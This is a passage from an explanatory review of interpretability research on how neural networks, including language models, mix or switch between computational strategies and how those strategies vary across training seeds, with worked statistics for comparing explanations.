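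Finite mixtures, input-dependent shares, and blends do not use trial order, and their formulas apply to networks unchanged. The mixture in which each subject keeps to one strategy also carries over if the subjects are networks trained from different seeds. Trial order becomes informative again when a prompt contains the network's earlier choices and their results, as in the gambling tasks of Horowitz and Plonsky. A network could then persist with one strategy for 20 rounds and drop it after a loss.

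## What mixtures of strategies have been found in networks?

Researchers have reported networks that switch strategies depending on the input, networks that blend strategies within a single decision, and networks that change the proportions of their mixture during training.

### Different causal models for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, x, y and z. Interchange interventions show that the network holds the three numbers separately up to the fourth of its twelve layers, and that only the full total is left by layer 11. In the layers between, explanations that include a partial sum are all partly right. The one with x + y does best, probably because the network reads from left to right and cannot use z while it processes y. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that a middle layer holds different quantities for different inputs, but a layer that partly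 represents several quantities on every input could also give intermediate scores.

They therefore build a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into sets and gives each set its own high-level causal model. To illustrate, they suggest that the network might add x and y first when x is at most 3, add y and z first when x is 4, 5 or 6, and add all three at once when x is above 6.

Any input can go to the trivial model, whose only variable is the full total, so perfect accuracy is easy to get. An explanation therefore needs two scores. Its faithfulness is its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Its strength is the share of inputs that do not go to the trivial model:

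$$\text{strength} = 1-\frac{\text{inputs given to the trivial model}}{\text{all inputs}}$$

Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness and zero strength, while assigning them all to "x + y first" gives a strength of 1 and a faithfulness equal to that model's IIA.

To decide which inputs go where, Pîslar and colleagues draw an evaluation graph for each causal model. Every possible input is a point. For each pair of inputs they run two swaps, using each input once as the base and once as the source. The line between the two points gets a weight of 1 if the causal model predicts both results, 0.5 if it predicts one, and 0 if it predicts neither. For a set of n inputs, the IIA is the average weight:

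$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{2\sum w_{ij}}{n(n-1)}$$

A greedy procedure then assigns the inputs, given a minimum faithfulness λ:

1. For each causal model, sort the unassigned inputs by how well they are connected in its graph.
2. Go through the inputs in that order, and add each one that keeps the IIA of the set at or above λ.
3. Keep the model with the largest set, and remove those inputs from all the graphs.
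4. Repeat until no model can take any more inputs, and give the rest to the trivial model.

The small worked example has eight inputs, and so 28 pairs, with λ set at 0.4. The weights in the better graph add up to 8, so its IIA is 0.29 and it fails the test. The procedure takes the graph's four best-connected inputs, skips the fifth and adds the sixth. These five have an IIA of 0.45 among themselves, so they form the first set. The other three have no connections to each other in the second graph, so they go to the trivial model. The result has a strength of 5/8 and a faithfulness of 0.45.

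In layer 7 on the real addition task, combinations covered more inputs than single models when λ was between 0.9 and 1, but not when it was 0.8.

### How much the Boolean result shows

The clearest figures come from a second task, in which GPT-2 small works out whether an expression such as "not (not True and False)" is true. Each expression contains two truth values, a connective (and/or), and three places that may or may not hold a "not", so there are 64 possible inputs. One candidate variable is the first truth value, X. Others are the operator in front of it, the value after that operator, and the value after the outer operator as well. (By De Morgan's laws, the outer "not" can move inside the brackets if "and" and "or" change places.)

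With λ at 1, every swap within a set has to succeed. At this setting, single causal models covered half of the inputs or fewer, and the best combination covered 88 percent. These figures need a baseline, because some swaps succeed even if the location under test has no effect on the output. Such a swap leaves the base input's answer unchanged, and the causal model also predicts no change if the variable is true for both inputs. All 32 inputs on which the variable is true therefore form a set in which every swap succeeds. A second variable can add half of the remaining 32 in the same way.

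| Causal models used | Reported coverage with λ = 1 | Best coverage from a location with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50% or less | 50% |
| X, or its operator, together with the value after the operator | 75% | 75% |
| The operator together with the value after both operators | 88% | 75% |

Only the last row beats the baseline, by eight inputs. The locations probably have some effect, because every model could cover all 64 inputs at a threshold of 0.8, while a location with no effect would have an IIA of about 0.75. But the rise from 50 to 75 percent is not evidence that the network switches between two procedures. The addition task is harder to pass by accident, because the sum of x and y has 19 possible values, so a location with no effect could cover at most a tenth of the inputs with one causal model.

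The score also leaves out swaps between inputs in different sets. If the best combination were a set of 32 inputs and a set of 24, the two sets would contain 88 percent of the inputs, but swaps within them would make up only 38 percent of all possible swaps.

Pîslar and colleagues built the sets from all the possible inputs and scored them on the same inputs. They report no test on held-out inputs and no rule for assigning inputs to sets. The division by the size of x is only an illustration. The result therefore resembles a mixture that gives each trial its own strategy label, but it is slightly less flexible because an input can join a set only if it swaps well with the inputs already there. A stronger test would divide half of the inputs into sets, find a rule that describes the division, and use that rule to predict which swaps succeed among the other half.

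A follow-up, *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), sets out a four-step procedure for finding regions of the input space where an explanation holds completely, and for extending the result beyond the inputs analysed. If such a region has a short description, new inputs can refute the claim that the explanation holds there.

### Three ways to retrieve a name

A language model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" can answer the question of who loves pie. Earlier studies, mostly of short lists, concluded that the network finds the position of the clause about pie and then looks up the name at that position. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested this on lists of up to 20 clauses. They used nine networks from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, and found that position is one of three mechanisms:

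- The positional mechanism retrieves whatever is in the clause at a certain position, such as the second.
- The lexical mechanism retrieves whatever is in the same clause as the word in the question.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

These networks need the reflexive mechanism because information in them flows only from earlier words to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the network processes "Tim" before it reaches "tea", so it can't store "tea" with "Tim". To answer who loves tea, it has to pick up a pointer to "Tim" from "tea" and then follow it.

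On an ordinary question all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed pairs of inputs for an interchange intervention, such as this one:

| Clause | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| The question asks what this person loves | Tim | Ann |

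They copy the network's state at the last word of the source, in the last layer before the network retrieves the answer, and paste it into the base. If the state holds a position, that position is clause 2, so the network should answer "jam". If it holds the word "Ann", the network should look for Ann in the base and answer "ale". If it holds a pointer to "pie", the network should answer "pie". If the swap has no effect, the answer stays "tea". Each pair is therefore a diagnostic input for all three mechanisms.

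The swap might have copied a finished answer instead of a pointer, because "pie" is also the correct answer in the source. Gur-Arieh and colleagues checked this by changing the source so that its answer, "cod", appeared nowhere in the base. If the state had contained the finished answer, the network would have output "cod". It did not, but it did output "cod" when they made the swap one layer later.

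In lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the beginning or the end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered most there. Many of the other answers came from clauses close to the right position, as if the positional signal were imprecise. When each clause contained three items, the network relied more on the reflexive mechanism if the answer was the first item, and more on the lexical one if it was the last.

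### An equation for the blend

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote the mixture as a process model that adds up three contributions. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the clauses to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. The score of the candidate answer in clause i is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

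The first term is a bell curve centred on clause i_P, so neighbouring clauses get part of the score. Its width σ is a quadratic function of the position, so it can be narrow at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. Each of the other two terms raises the score of a single clause by a weight that depends on that clause's position. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With 20 clauses, the equation has 44 adjustable numbers.

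They fitted the equation to Gemma 2 2B. For each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R, they ran 150 swaps and averaged the network's probabilities over the 20 candidate answers. They used 70 percent of these averages to fit the weights and another 15 percent for the final test. This tested the equation on combinations that were not used to fit it, a check that the combined causal models lacked.

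To compare predicted probabilities q with the network's probabilities p, they used the Jensen–Shannon similarity:

$$\mathrm{JSS}=1-\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)-\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with logarithms to base 2. The similarity is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no answer in common. These are the results for a task about musicians, in which each clause names a person, a style of music and an instrument:

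| Explanation | Answer is first item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, exact | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every clause | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

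### Why a partly true account can score below guessing

The older account, in which the network looks up an exact position, averages 0.44, below the 0.50 from spreading the probability evenly over all 20 clauses. Yet the positional mechanism exists, and the blend fits much worse without it. The older account scores so badly because it has no error model. It assigns a probability of 1 to one clause and 0 to the rest, so its score drops sharply whenever the network puts some probability elsewhere.

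Suppose the positional mechanism points to clause 10, and the network divides its probability equally among clauses 8 to 12, with 0.2 for each. The exact account, which puts all the probability on clause 10, has a similarity of 0.39 to the network's distribution. An even spread over all 20 clauses has a higher similarity, 0.45, although it doesn't use the position at all. If we keep the same claim about the mechanism but add a crude error model, which gives clause 10 a probability of 0.2 and divides the rest equally among the other 19 clauses, the similarity rises from 0.39 to 0.52.

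The table shows the same effect in the real data. Replacing the exact position with a bell curve raises the average from 0.44 to 0.76, still with one mechanism. Adding the other two mechanisms raises it to 0.95. More than half of the improvement over the older account comes from allowing the position to be imprecise.

Whether the older, exact account does worse than guessing also depends on the measure and the network. Kullback–Leibler divergence weighted by the network's probabilities heavily penalises the exact account for the answers it rules out, so guessing evenly among the answers scores much better. When the divergence is weighted by the explanation's probabilities instead, the exact account scores better in all three columns. In Qwen2.5 7B, the exact account and even guessing have about the same Jensen–Shannon similarity on this task.

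### What a similarity of 0.95 means

The 95 percent agreement that Gur-Arieh and colleagues report is the similarity between the equation's distribution and the network's distribution averaged over 150 swaps, not the share of the network's decisions that the equation predicts. Suppose that for one combination of clauses the network gives the lexical answer a probability of 1 in 75 swaps and the positional answer a probability of 1 in the other 75. The average gives each answer a probability of 0.5. An equation that predicts 0.5 for each has a perfect similarity of 1, but can predict only half of the decisions.

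The network in this example also switches between mechanisms rather than blending them. It uses one mechanism for some sets of names and another for the rest, and averaging hides the difference. The equation describes a blend within each decision, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer two further results as evidence for that blend. The network's average scores have a separate bump or spike for each mechanism, and when two mechanisms favour the same answer, the network nearly always gives it. However, a network that switched could also produce both results. The scores from single swaps would be more informative, because a blend should raise the scores of several answers at once, whereas switching should raise one at a time.

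The average scores also show an interaction that the equation leaves out. The lexical mechanism has more influence when it points to a clause near the one the positional mechanism points to, and less when it points to a clause near the one the reflexive mechanism points to. The equation adds the terms, so the lexical weight does not depend on the distance between the clauses. The similarity is still 0.95, so the omission evidently makes little difference on average.

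Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well the pattern holds in longer texts by putting filler sentences between the clauses. The pattern changed little at first, but with about 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional mechanism became very imprecise in the first half of the list. The researchers suggest this may help explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long texts. Weights fitted to short lists would presumably need refitting for long ones.

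A later study, *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), uses the same kind of swap but classifies each sample as positional, lexical, reflexive, unknown or unaffected, and reports how common each outcome is instead of averaging probabilities. Each mechanism predicts a different answer, and an answer that fits none of them counts as unknown, so these labels are constrained in a way that trial-by-trial labels for two rival strategies may not be. But they record only which mechanism had the most influence, so they don't show whether it produced the answer alone or only slightly outweighed the others.

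### Arithmetic by many small rules

There can be far more than three contributors. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concluded that the models combine many rules that each recognise a pattern in the numbers, rather than following a general procedure for arithmetic or recalling memorised answers. They call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

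In Llama-3 8B, the main example, one neuron activates when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. This rule alone cannot pick out 158. If another neuron raised the scores of answers ending in 8, 158, 168 and 178 would score highest, and further rules would have to separate them. Each neuron makes a small contribution, and the model gives the answer with the highest total. This is a blend within a decision, like adding number and unit cues when comparing lengths.

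Nikankin and colleagues first looked for the circuit that produces the answers. For each of the four arithmetic operations, 200 neurons in each of 16 layers (about 1.5 percent of the neurons in those layers) were enough to preserve most of the behaviour. They then examined the neurons' activation patterns by eye, defined several types of rule, and wrote a program to match neurons to them. They counted a neuron as a match if the overlap between the prompts that activated it and the prompts to which the rule applies was above 0.6. By this criterion, 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation matched at least one rule.

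A broad enough list of rules will match many neurons by chance, so the experiments that switch neurons off matter more than the 91 percent. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on prompts to which the rule applies fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. For most rules, accuracy fell less on prompts to which the rule doesn't apply. Accuracy remained well above zero even on the prompts to which the rule applies, which fits the idea that several rules support each answer. In a second experiment, the researchers switched off neurons chosen separately for each prompt, according to the rules that apply to it. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that don't apply.

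Nikankin and colleagues calculated the circuit's faithfulness, 0.96, by comparing the score of the correct answer with the highest score of any answer. A circuit that scored a wrong answer slightly above the correct one would lose only a little faithfulness, so 0.96 is not a rate of correct predictions. They also found and tested the circuit only on prompts that the full network answers correctly, so the result doesn't show whether the circuit reproduces the network's mistakes.

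A separate analysis of the mistakes used 50 prompts that the network got right and 50 that it got wrong. On average, slightly more rule neurons were associated with the wrong answers than with the right ones, so a shortage of applicable rules does not explain the errors. However, these neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly more on the prompts that the network got right. This difference gives one reason why errors occur, but it does not predict which wrong answer the network will give. To compare the bag of heuristics with a rival explanation by likelihood, researchers would have to write down the rules and their weights and calculate a probability for every answer.

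In Pythia 6.9B, a network with public copies saved at different stages of training, the rules accumulated gradually, and training did not seem to replace one mechanism with another. At the earlier stages, the neurons that already followed their final rule accounted for 79 percent of the rules' total contribution on average. Switching off the relevant neurons sharply reduced accuracy at every stage tested. However, the network was already good at arithmetic at the earliest of these stages, so it could have used a different mechanism before then.

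### Weights that shift during training

In other tasks, the balance between two strategies does change as training continues. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to learn from examples in the prompt. In the simplest of their three tasks, the network receives a sequence of coloured balls from one urn and predicts the next colour. The training sequences come from a fixed collection of 4 to 4,096 urns, each with its own mix of colours.

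Two strategies make sense. The memorising predictor uses the full collection of urns. It calculates how probable each urn is, given the balls so far, and averages the urns' predictions, weighted by those probabilities. The generalising predictor uses only the sequence of balls. It counts each colour, adds one to each count, and predicts the colours in proportion to the totals.

Suppose the collection has two urns, one with 90 percent red balls and the other with 10 percent, and the sequence so far has three red balls and one blue. The memorising predictor assigns almost all the probability to the first urn, so it gives the next ball a 0.89 probability of being red. The generalising predictor gives 4/6, or 0.67. A network that uses both might give a probability between the two.

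Wurgaft and colleagues model the network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorising prediction M and the generalising prediction G:

$$h = w\,M + (1-w)\,G,\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}}$$

With w = 0.7, the network in the example would give red a probability of 0.82. What makes the account unusual is that it also predicts w, from the number of training steps N and the number of urns D:

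$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \ln 2\,\big(K_M(D)^{\beta}-K_G(D)^{\beta}\big)$$

ΔL is the amount by which memorising predicts the training sequences better than generalising does. K_M and K_G measure the complexity of the memorising and generalising predictors. In theory, each is the length of the shortest program that implements the predictor. Nobody can compute that length in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor and used the size of the smallest file. Only α, β and γ are fitted.

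The first term favours memorising and grows with training. The second is a penalty for complexity that stays fixed during training, and it counts against memorising because a long list of urns takes a lot of space. With a moderate number of urns, the network should therefore generalise at first and memorise later. With more urns, the penalty is larger and memorising has a smaller advantage in prediction, so the change should come much later. In the trained networks, the time of the change did rise more than proportionally with the number of urns, although the last two points deviated from the predicted curve.

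Each network has a single value of w for all inputs. The account therefore describes a constant blend whose proportions depend on training, and does not allow the network to memorise for some sequences and generalise for others.

### Three parameters instead of nine hundred

Park, Lubana and colleagues had earlier used a looser version of the same idea in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (2024). They trained networks on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, and described the networks' predictions as a weighted average of the predictions of four algorithms. Each algorithm either tries to match the sequence to a source from training or works only from the current sequence, and uses either symbol frequencies or how often one symbol follows another. Shuffling a sequence helps distinguish these algorithms because it preserves the symbols'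 frequencies but destroys their order.

The weighted average of the four algorithms matched the networks' probabilities almost perfectly, but Park and colleagues fitted the weights separately for each combination of training time and number of sources. Wurgaft and colleagues calculate that fitting separate weights in their own experiments would often take more than 900 parameters for one design of network and task, compared with three for their rule. Separate weights can describe how the balance changes, but only the rule can predict the balance under a new condition. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore fitted the rule to 80 percent of the conditions and kept the rest for testing.

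Across the experiments, the rule's predictions had an average R² of 0.97 in a task where the network fits a line to points, and an average rank correlation of 0.97 with the network's predictions in the urn task. In a classification task, the rule scored 0.92 on a different measure. These results are for sequences from the training tasks, so they don't show how well the rule would predict behaviour on unfamiliar sequences.

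The count of three parameters leaves out one adjustment. In three versions of the classification task, the rule gave memorising too little weight when there were few items to memorise. The researchers multiplied the estimated code size of the generalising predictor by five in those versions, and the rule then fit well. They report the adjustment and treat it as a sign that compressed file size is an imperfect measure of what is complicated for a transformer. But they made it after seeing the misfit, so those three versions are weaker evidence for the rule than the others.

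### Nearer is not the same as near

To show which predictor a network resembles more, Wurgaft and colleagues use a relative distance. If d(h, M) is the distance between the predictions of the network and those of the memorising predictor, and the other distances have the corresponding meaning, it is

$$d_{\text{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}\right)$$

A value of 0 means that the network matches the generalising predictor, and 1 means that it matches the memorising one, provided that the network's predictions lie on a straight line between the two. Without that condition, very different networks can have the same value. In this example, the two predictors are a distance of 1 apart:

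| | Distance to memorising | Distance to generalising | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network between the two | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Network far from both | 10.0 | 10.5 | 0.75 |

The first network could well be a blend with w = 0.75. The second uses neither strategy and matches both poorly, one slightly less so than the other. Relative fit has the same problem.

Such networks occur early in training. In the line-fitting task, a network may at first predict the same average value whatever the examples. The relative distance can then fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and Wurgaft and colleagues set it to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. They apply their rule only once the best average of the two predictors matches the network reasonably closely. They chose the threshold for this by judgement, at 10 or 20 percent above the smallest mismatch, depending on the task. The weight w correlates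 with the relative distance at 0.98 or higher in all three tasks, but both are calculated from the same network outputs, so the correlation does not independently confirm that the network contains two predictors.

Even in a well-trained network, the relative distance can shift towards the memorising predictor while the network's predictions become more like those of the generalising predictor. This happened with 256 or 512 line-fitting tasks in the training set. The networks kept getting closer to the generalising predictor throughout training, but they approached the memorising predictor faster. Someone who saw only the relative distance might conclude that the networks were losing their ability to generalise. Wurgaft and colleagues also report both absolute distances, which show that the networks were getting closer to both predictors.

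## Do networks trained from different seeds use the same strategy?

Training starts from random weights and usually presents the examples in random order, so two networks with the same design and training data can end up with different weights if their seeds differ. Even if both answer nearly every question correctly, an explanation that is true of one may not hold for the other.

Each seed is like a participant in a psychology experiment. With a million trials from one network, researchers can describe that network very precisely, but they can't tell how common its strategy is. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that most circuit studies examine only one network, and that researchers who average over seeds implicitly treat the differences between them as noise. Averaging does little harm if every network uses the same strategy with slightly different weights, but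 it can hide that some networks use a different strategy.

### The Clock and the Pizza

The best-known dispute about this question concerns modular addition, the clock-face arithmetic in which 10 plus 3 is 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task with 59 numbers instead of 12. Many networks represented each number *a* as a point on a circle with coordinates (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/59 and the whole number *k* sets the distance between neighbouring numbers on the circle.

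In the Clock algorithm, which earlier researchers had described, the network adds the two angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. They add up to 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, the position of 1. To add angles this way, a network has to multiply coordinates, which attention allows it to do.

In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points to get a midpoint inside the circle. Pairs with the same total have midpoints on the same line through the centre. For example, 10 and 3, 6 and 7, and 12 and 1 all add up to 1, so their midpoints are all on one line. The network then works out which line the midpoint is on, which requires only something like an absolute value. The method is weak for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines cross. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of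 2 and 8 are both there, although the totals are 8 and 10.

The two algorithms give a candidate answer c different scores:

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is close to zero when a and b are nearly opposite on a circle. Networks compensate by using several circles with different values of k, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, compared with 91.4 percent for three circles. The network was therefore running several imperfect copies of the algorithm at once. They suggest that other networks may combine Clock circles with Pizza circles.

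They used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how an answer's score responds to small changes in the representation of a and in that of b. It is the average cosine similarity between the two responses, so it equals 1 if they are always identical, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. Distance irrelevance is based on the scores of the correct answers:

$$q=\frac{\text{average standard deviation among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{standard deviation among all pairs}}$$

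A low q means that the score depends mainly on how far apart the two numbers are, which also points to the Pizza algorithm. These are the results for two typical networks:

| | Constant attention | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Algorithm according to Zhong and colleagues | Pizza | Clock |

For each circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75 percent. The Clock formula does fairly well even in a network that Zhong and colleagues classify as Pizza, because the two formulas share a factor.

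They then mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. Networks with little learned attention mostly used the Pizza algorithm, and those with more mostly used the Clock, with a sharp change in between. All the networks they compared answered every validation question correctly, so accuracy could not have revealed the change. Each run used its own randomly chosen proportion, so these results mainly show the effect of a design setting, although Zhong and colleagues report that initialisation matters too. The two algorithms also don't describe every network. By the researchers' criterion, only 34 percent of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones represented numbers on circles.

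### Did the networks really use different algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm. They examined the input to the first layer of neurons after attention, grouping the neurons that use the same circle. If a network had already added the angles, as in the Clock algorithm, this input would depend only on their sum and form a circle. In the Clock network published in the earlier study, the input formed a filled disc, the shape that midpoints produce. Two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of its variance, as in the Pizza network.

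The same pattern held across hundreds of trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recorded the pair of numbers that activated each neuron most. The two numbers were usually close together on the circle, and the distributions of these pairs were nearly the same for constant and learned attention. The exception was a design that joins the two numbers' representations end to end instead of adding them. Its neurons kept the positions of both numbers, which takes four dimensions.

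*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that the published Clock and Pizza networks share an algorithm. In both, each group of neurons responds to numbers spaced at roughly regular intervals, and the network combines groups with different intervals to find the answer.

The disc is strong evidence against the original account of the Clock network, because it shows that the network had not yet added the angles at the stage where that account says it had. The distance irrelevance of 0.85 is less of an obstacle than it seems, since the distance between the numbers could still account for up to 28 percent of the variance in the scores. But a common first step does not explain why the two networks differ in their gradients and output scores. The later work makes it doubtful that the networks used different algorithms, but it does not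 show that they are alike at every stage.

### Similar timing, different positions

Language models show a different mix of agreement and variation. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads that attend mainly to the preceding token. He measured each head's average attention to the preceding token at 16 points in training, using nine seeds of each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters.

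These heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in every network. The curves showing their development had an average correlation of 0.99 between networks of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between networks of different sizes. The heads' positions varied more. In the smallest model, the strongest heads were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. An explanation that names a particular head may therefore be wrong about a network trained from another seed, even if that network contains a head that behaves the same way. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and did not test whether they affect the networks' predictions in the same way.

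Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, found that timing was consistent across seeds but strategy was not. They trained transformers with 26 million parameters on short artificial documents. An English equivalent could be three statements that Ann lives in Rome, then one that she lives in Oslo, followed by the question of where she lives. The correct answer is always the latest value. In every training document this is also the value mentioned least often, so "choose the latest" and "choose the rarest" both give the correct answer in training.

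To separate the rules, Liao and Liang kept the first "Rome" and changed the others to "Oslo". Oslo is still the latest value, but Rome is now the rarest. They then measured the share of cases in which the edit raised the network's odds of answering "Rome" instead of "Oslo". A share near 1 means that the network favours rare values, and a share near 0 means that it favours repeated ones. If the network uses only the order, the edit should raise the odds about as often as it lowers them, giving a share around 0.5. The share reflects only the direction of the change in odds, so the network's answer need not change.

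The 25 training conditions differed in how often the old value was repeated and how far the update was from the question. Each condition had three seeds. All 75 networks were at least 99.9 percent accurate, but in 13 conditions the share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme condition, the three shares were 0.10, 0.48 and 0.98, and the standard error from the choice of documents was only about 0.025. A researcher who trained only one of these three networks could have found overwhelming evidence that repetition helps a value (from the first network) or hurts it (from the third).

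The average over seeds was more orderly, rising from 0.48 with three repetitions to 0.96 with twelve, then falling to 0.88 with sixteen. The networks also learned to look up the right item at consistent times, around step 6,000 with three repetitions and before step 1,000 with sixteen. Liao and Liang argue that the data could determine when a mechanism appeared but not which one, because both rules fit every training document. Such exact equivalence must be rare in ordinary text, so strategies may vary less between seeds of an ordinary language model.

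### Two peaks instead of one

Results from different seeds can form separate clusters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, one group of networks did well on the longer numbers and another did badly, with few in between. As the networks got larger, the share that did well rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. Someone who trained one network of each size might see either a sudden improvement or a smooth one, depending on the seed.

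Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training it from the start many times would have taken too much computation, so they reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values 80 times and continued training each time. When 10 percent of the new training data were multiple-choice questions, some networks scored near zero on a multiple-choice test and others scored 25 percent (the level of guessing) or more. The two groups remained separate when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy. When multiple-choice questions made up more than 20 percent of the data, all 80 networks scored around 25 percent or higher.

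An average over two such groups may not describe any of the networks. But the low-scoring language models had mostly failed to learn the answer format, so this split is evidence that some models succeeded and others failed, rather than that they found two working strategies. The 80 networks also shared most of their original weights, so fully independent networks might vary more.

### Estimating how common each strategy is

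Researchers who study people have a method for groups whose members may use different strategies. Suppose 20 networks differ only in their seeds, and we compute a log-likelihood for strategies A and B on each network, corrected for flexibility. The log-likelihood is 3 units higher for A on each of 14 networks, and 10 units higher for B on each of the other six.

The simplest method is to add up the evidence across networks. A gets 14 × 3 = 42 units and B gets 6 × 10 = 60, so B leads by 18 units, or about 66 million to one. This would be the right calculation if all the networks had to use the same strategy. But most of them appear to use A, and B leads only because the evidence for it is stronger in a few networks. With ten times as many trials from each network, B would lead by 180 units.

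Stephan, Penny and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian model selection for group studies*, instead let the strategy differ between subjects and estimate how common each strategy is. They use the finite mixture in which each subject keeps to one strategy. Let r be the share of networks that use A. If every value of r is equally plausible beforehand, the most probable value here is 68 percent, the average is 66.5 percent, and there is a 95 percent chance that r is between 45 and 85 percent.

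One network with extreme evidence has a limited effect on this estimate. *Formal Comparison of Dual-Parameter Temporal Discounting Models in Controls and Pathological Gamblers* explains that the probability that a strategy produced one subject's data can't exceed 1, however strongly the data favour it. Stephan and colleagues found their method considerably more robust to outliers than adding up the evidence.

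The usual summary is the exceedance probability, the probability that one strategy is more common than any other. For A it is 94 percent, just below the 95 percent that the gambling study treats as decisive. Unlimited trials from the same 20 networks would raise it only to 96 percent, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the number of networks.

A later correction allows for the possibility that the strategies are equally common and that the observed difference is due to chance. The MBB team's *Bayesian model selection for group studies*, a guide to software for the method, gives the formula for this protected exceedance probability:

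$$\text{PEP}=(1-\text{BOR})\times\text{EP}+\frac{\text{BOR}}{K}$$

EP is the exceedance probability, K is the number of strategies, and BOR is the probability that all strategies are equally common. If equal and unequal frequencies are equally likely beforehand, BOR is 0.52 in the example, and the protected probability that A is more common is only 71 percent. So 14 networks out of 20 are weaker evidence of a majority than the first figure suggests.

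None of the seed studies described above uses this method. Liao and Liang report the range across seeds, and Zhao and colleagues show the full distribution. Trott includes the seed as a random effect in regressions, which allows the amount of attention to vary between networks but does not assign them to different strategies. The method does not require human subjects, only a log-likelihood for each network and strategy.

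### How many seeds are enough?

If a share f of networks use a rare strategy, the chance that n seeds all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. The table shows how many seeds are needed for a 95 percent chance of including at least one network that uses it.

| Share of networks using the strategy | Seeds needed | Chance that three seeds all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 13% |
| 25% | 11 | 42% |
| 10% | 29 | 73% |
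| 5% | 59 | 86% |
| 1% | 299 | 97% |

Finding the same strategy in networks trained from three seeds is weak evidence that the strategy is universal. Even if 63 percent of networks used a different strategy, a sample of three would include none of them one time in 20. A sample of nine would have the same chance of including none if 28 percent used a different strategy.

These numbers assume that researchers classify every network correctly. If the method wrongly assigns one network in 20 to strategy B, then finding one network assigned to B among 20 seeds is no evidence that any network uses it. Researchers can estimate this error rate beforehand with model recovery.

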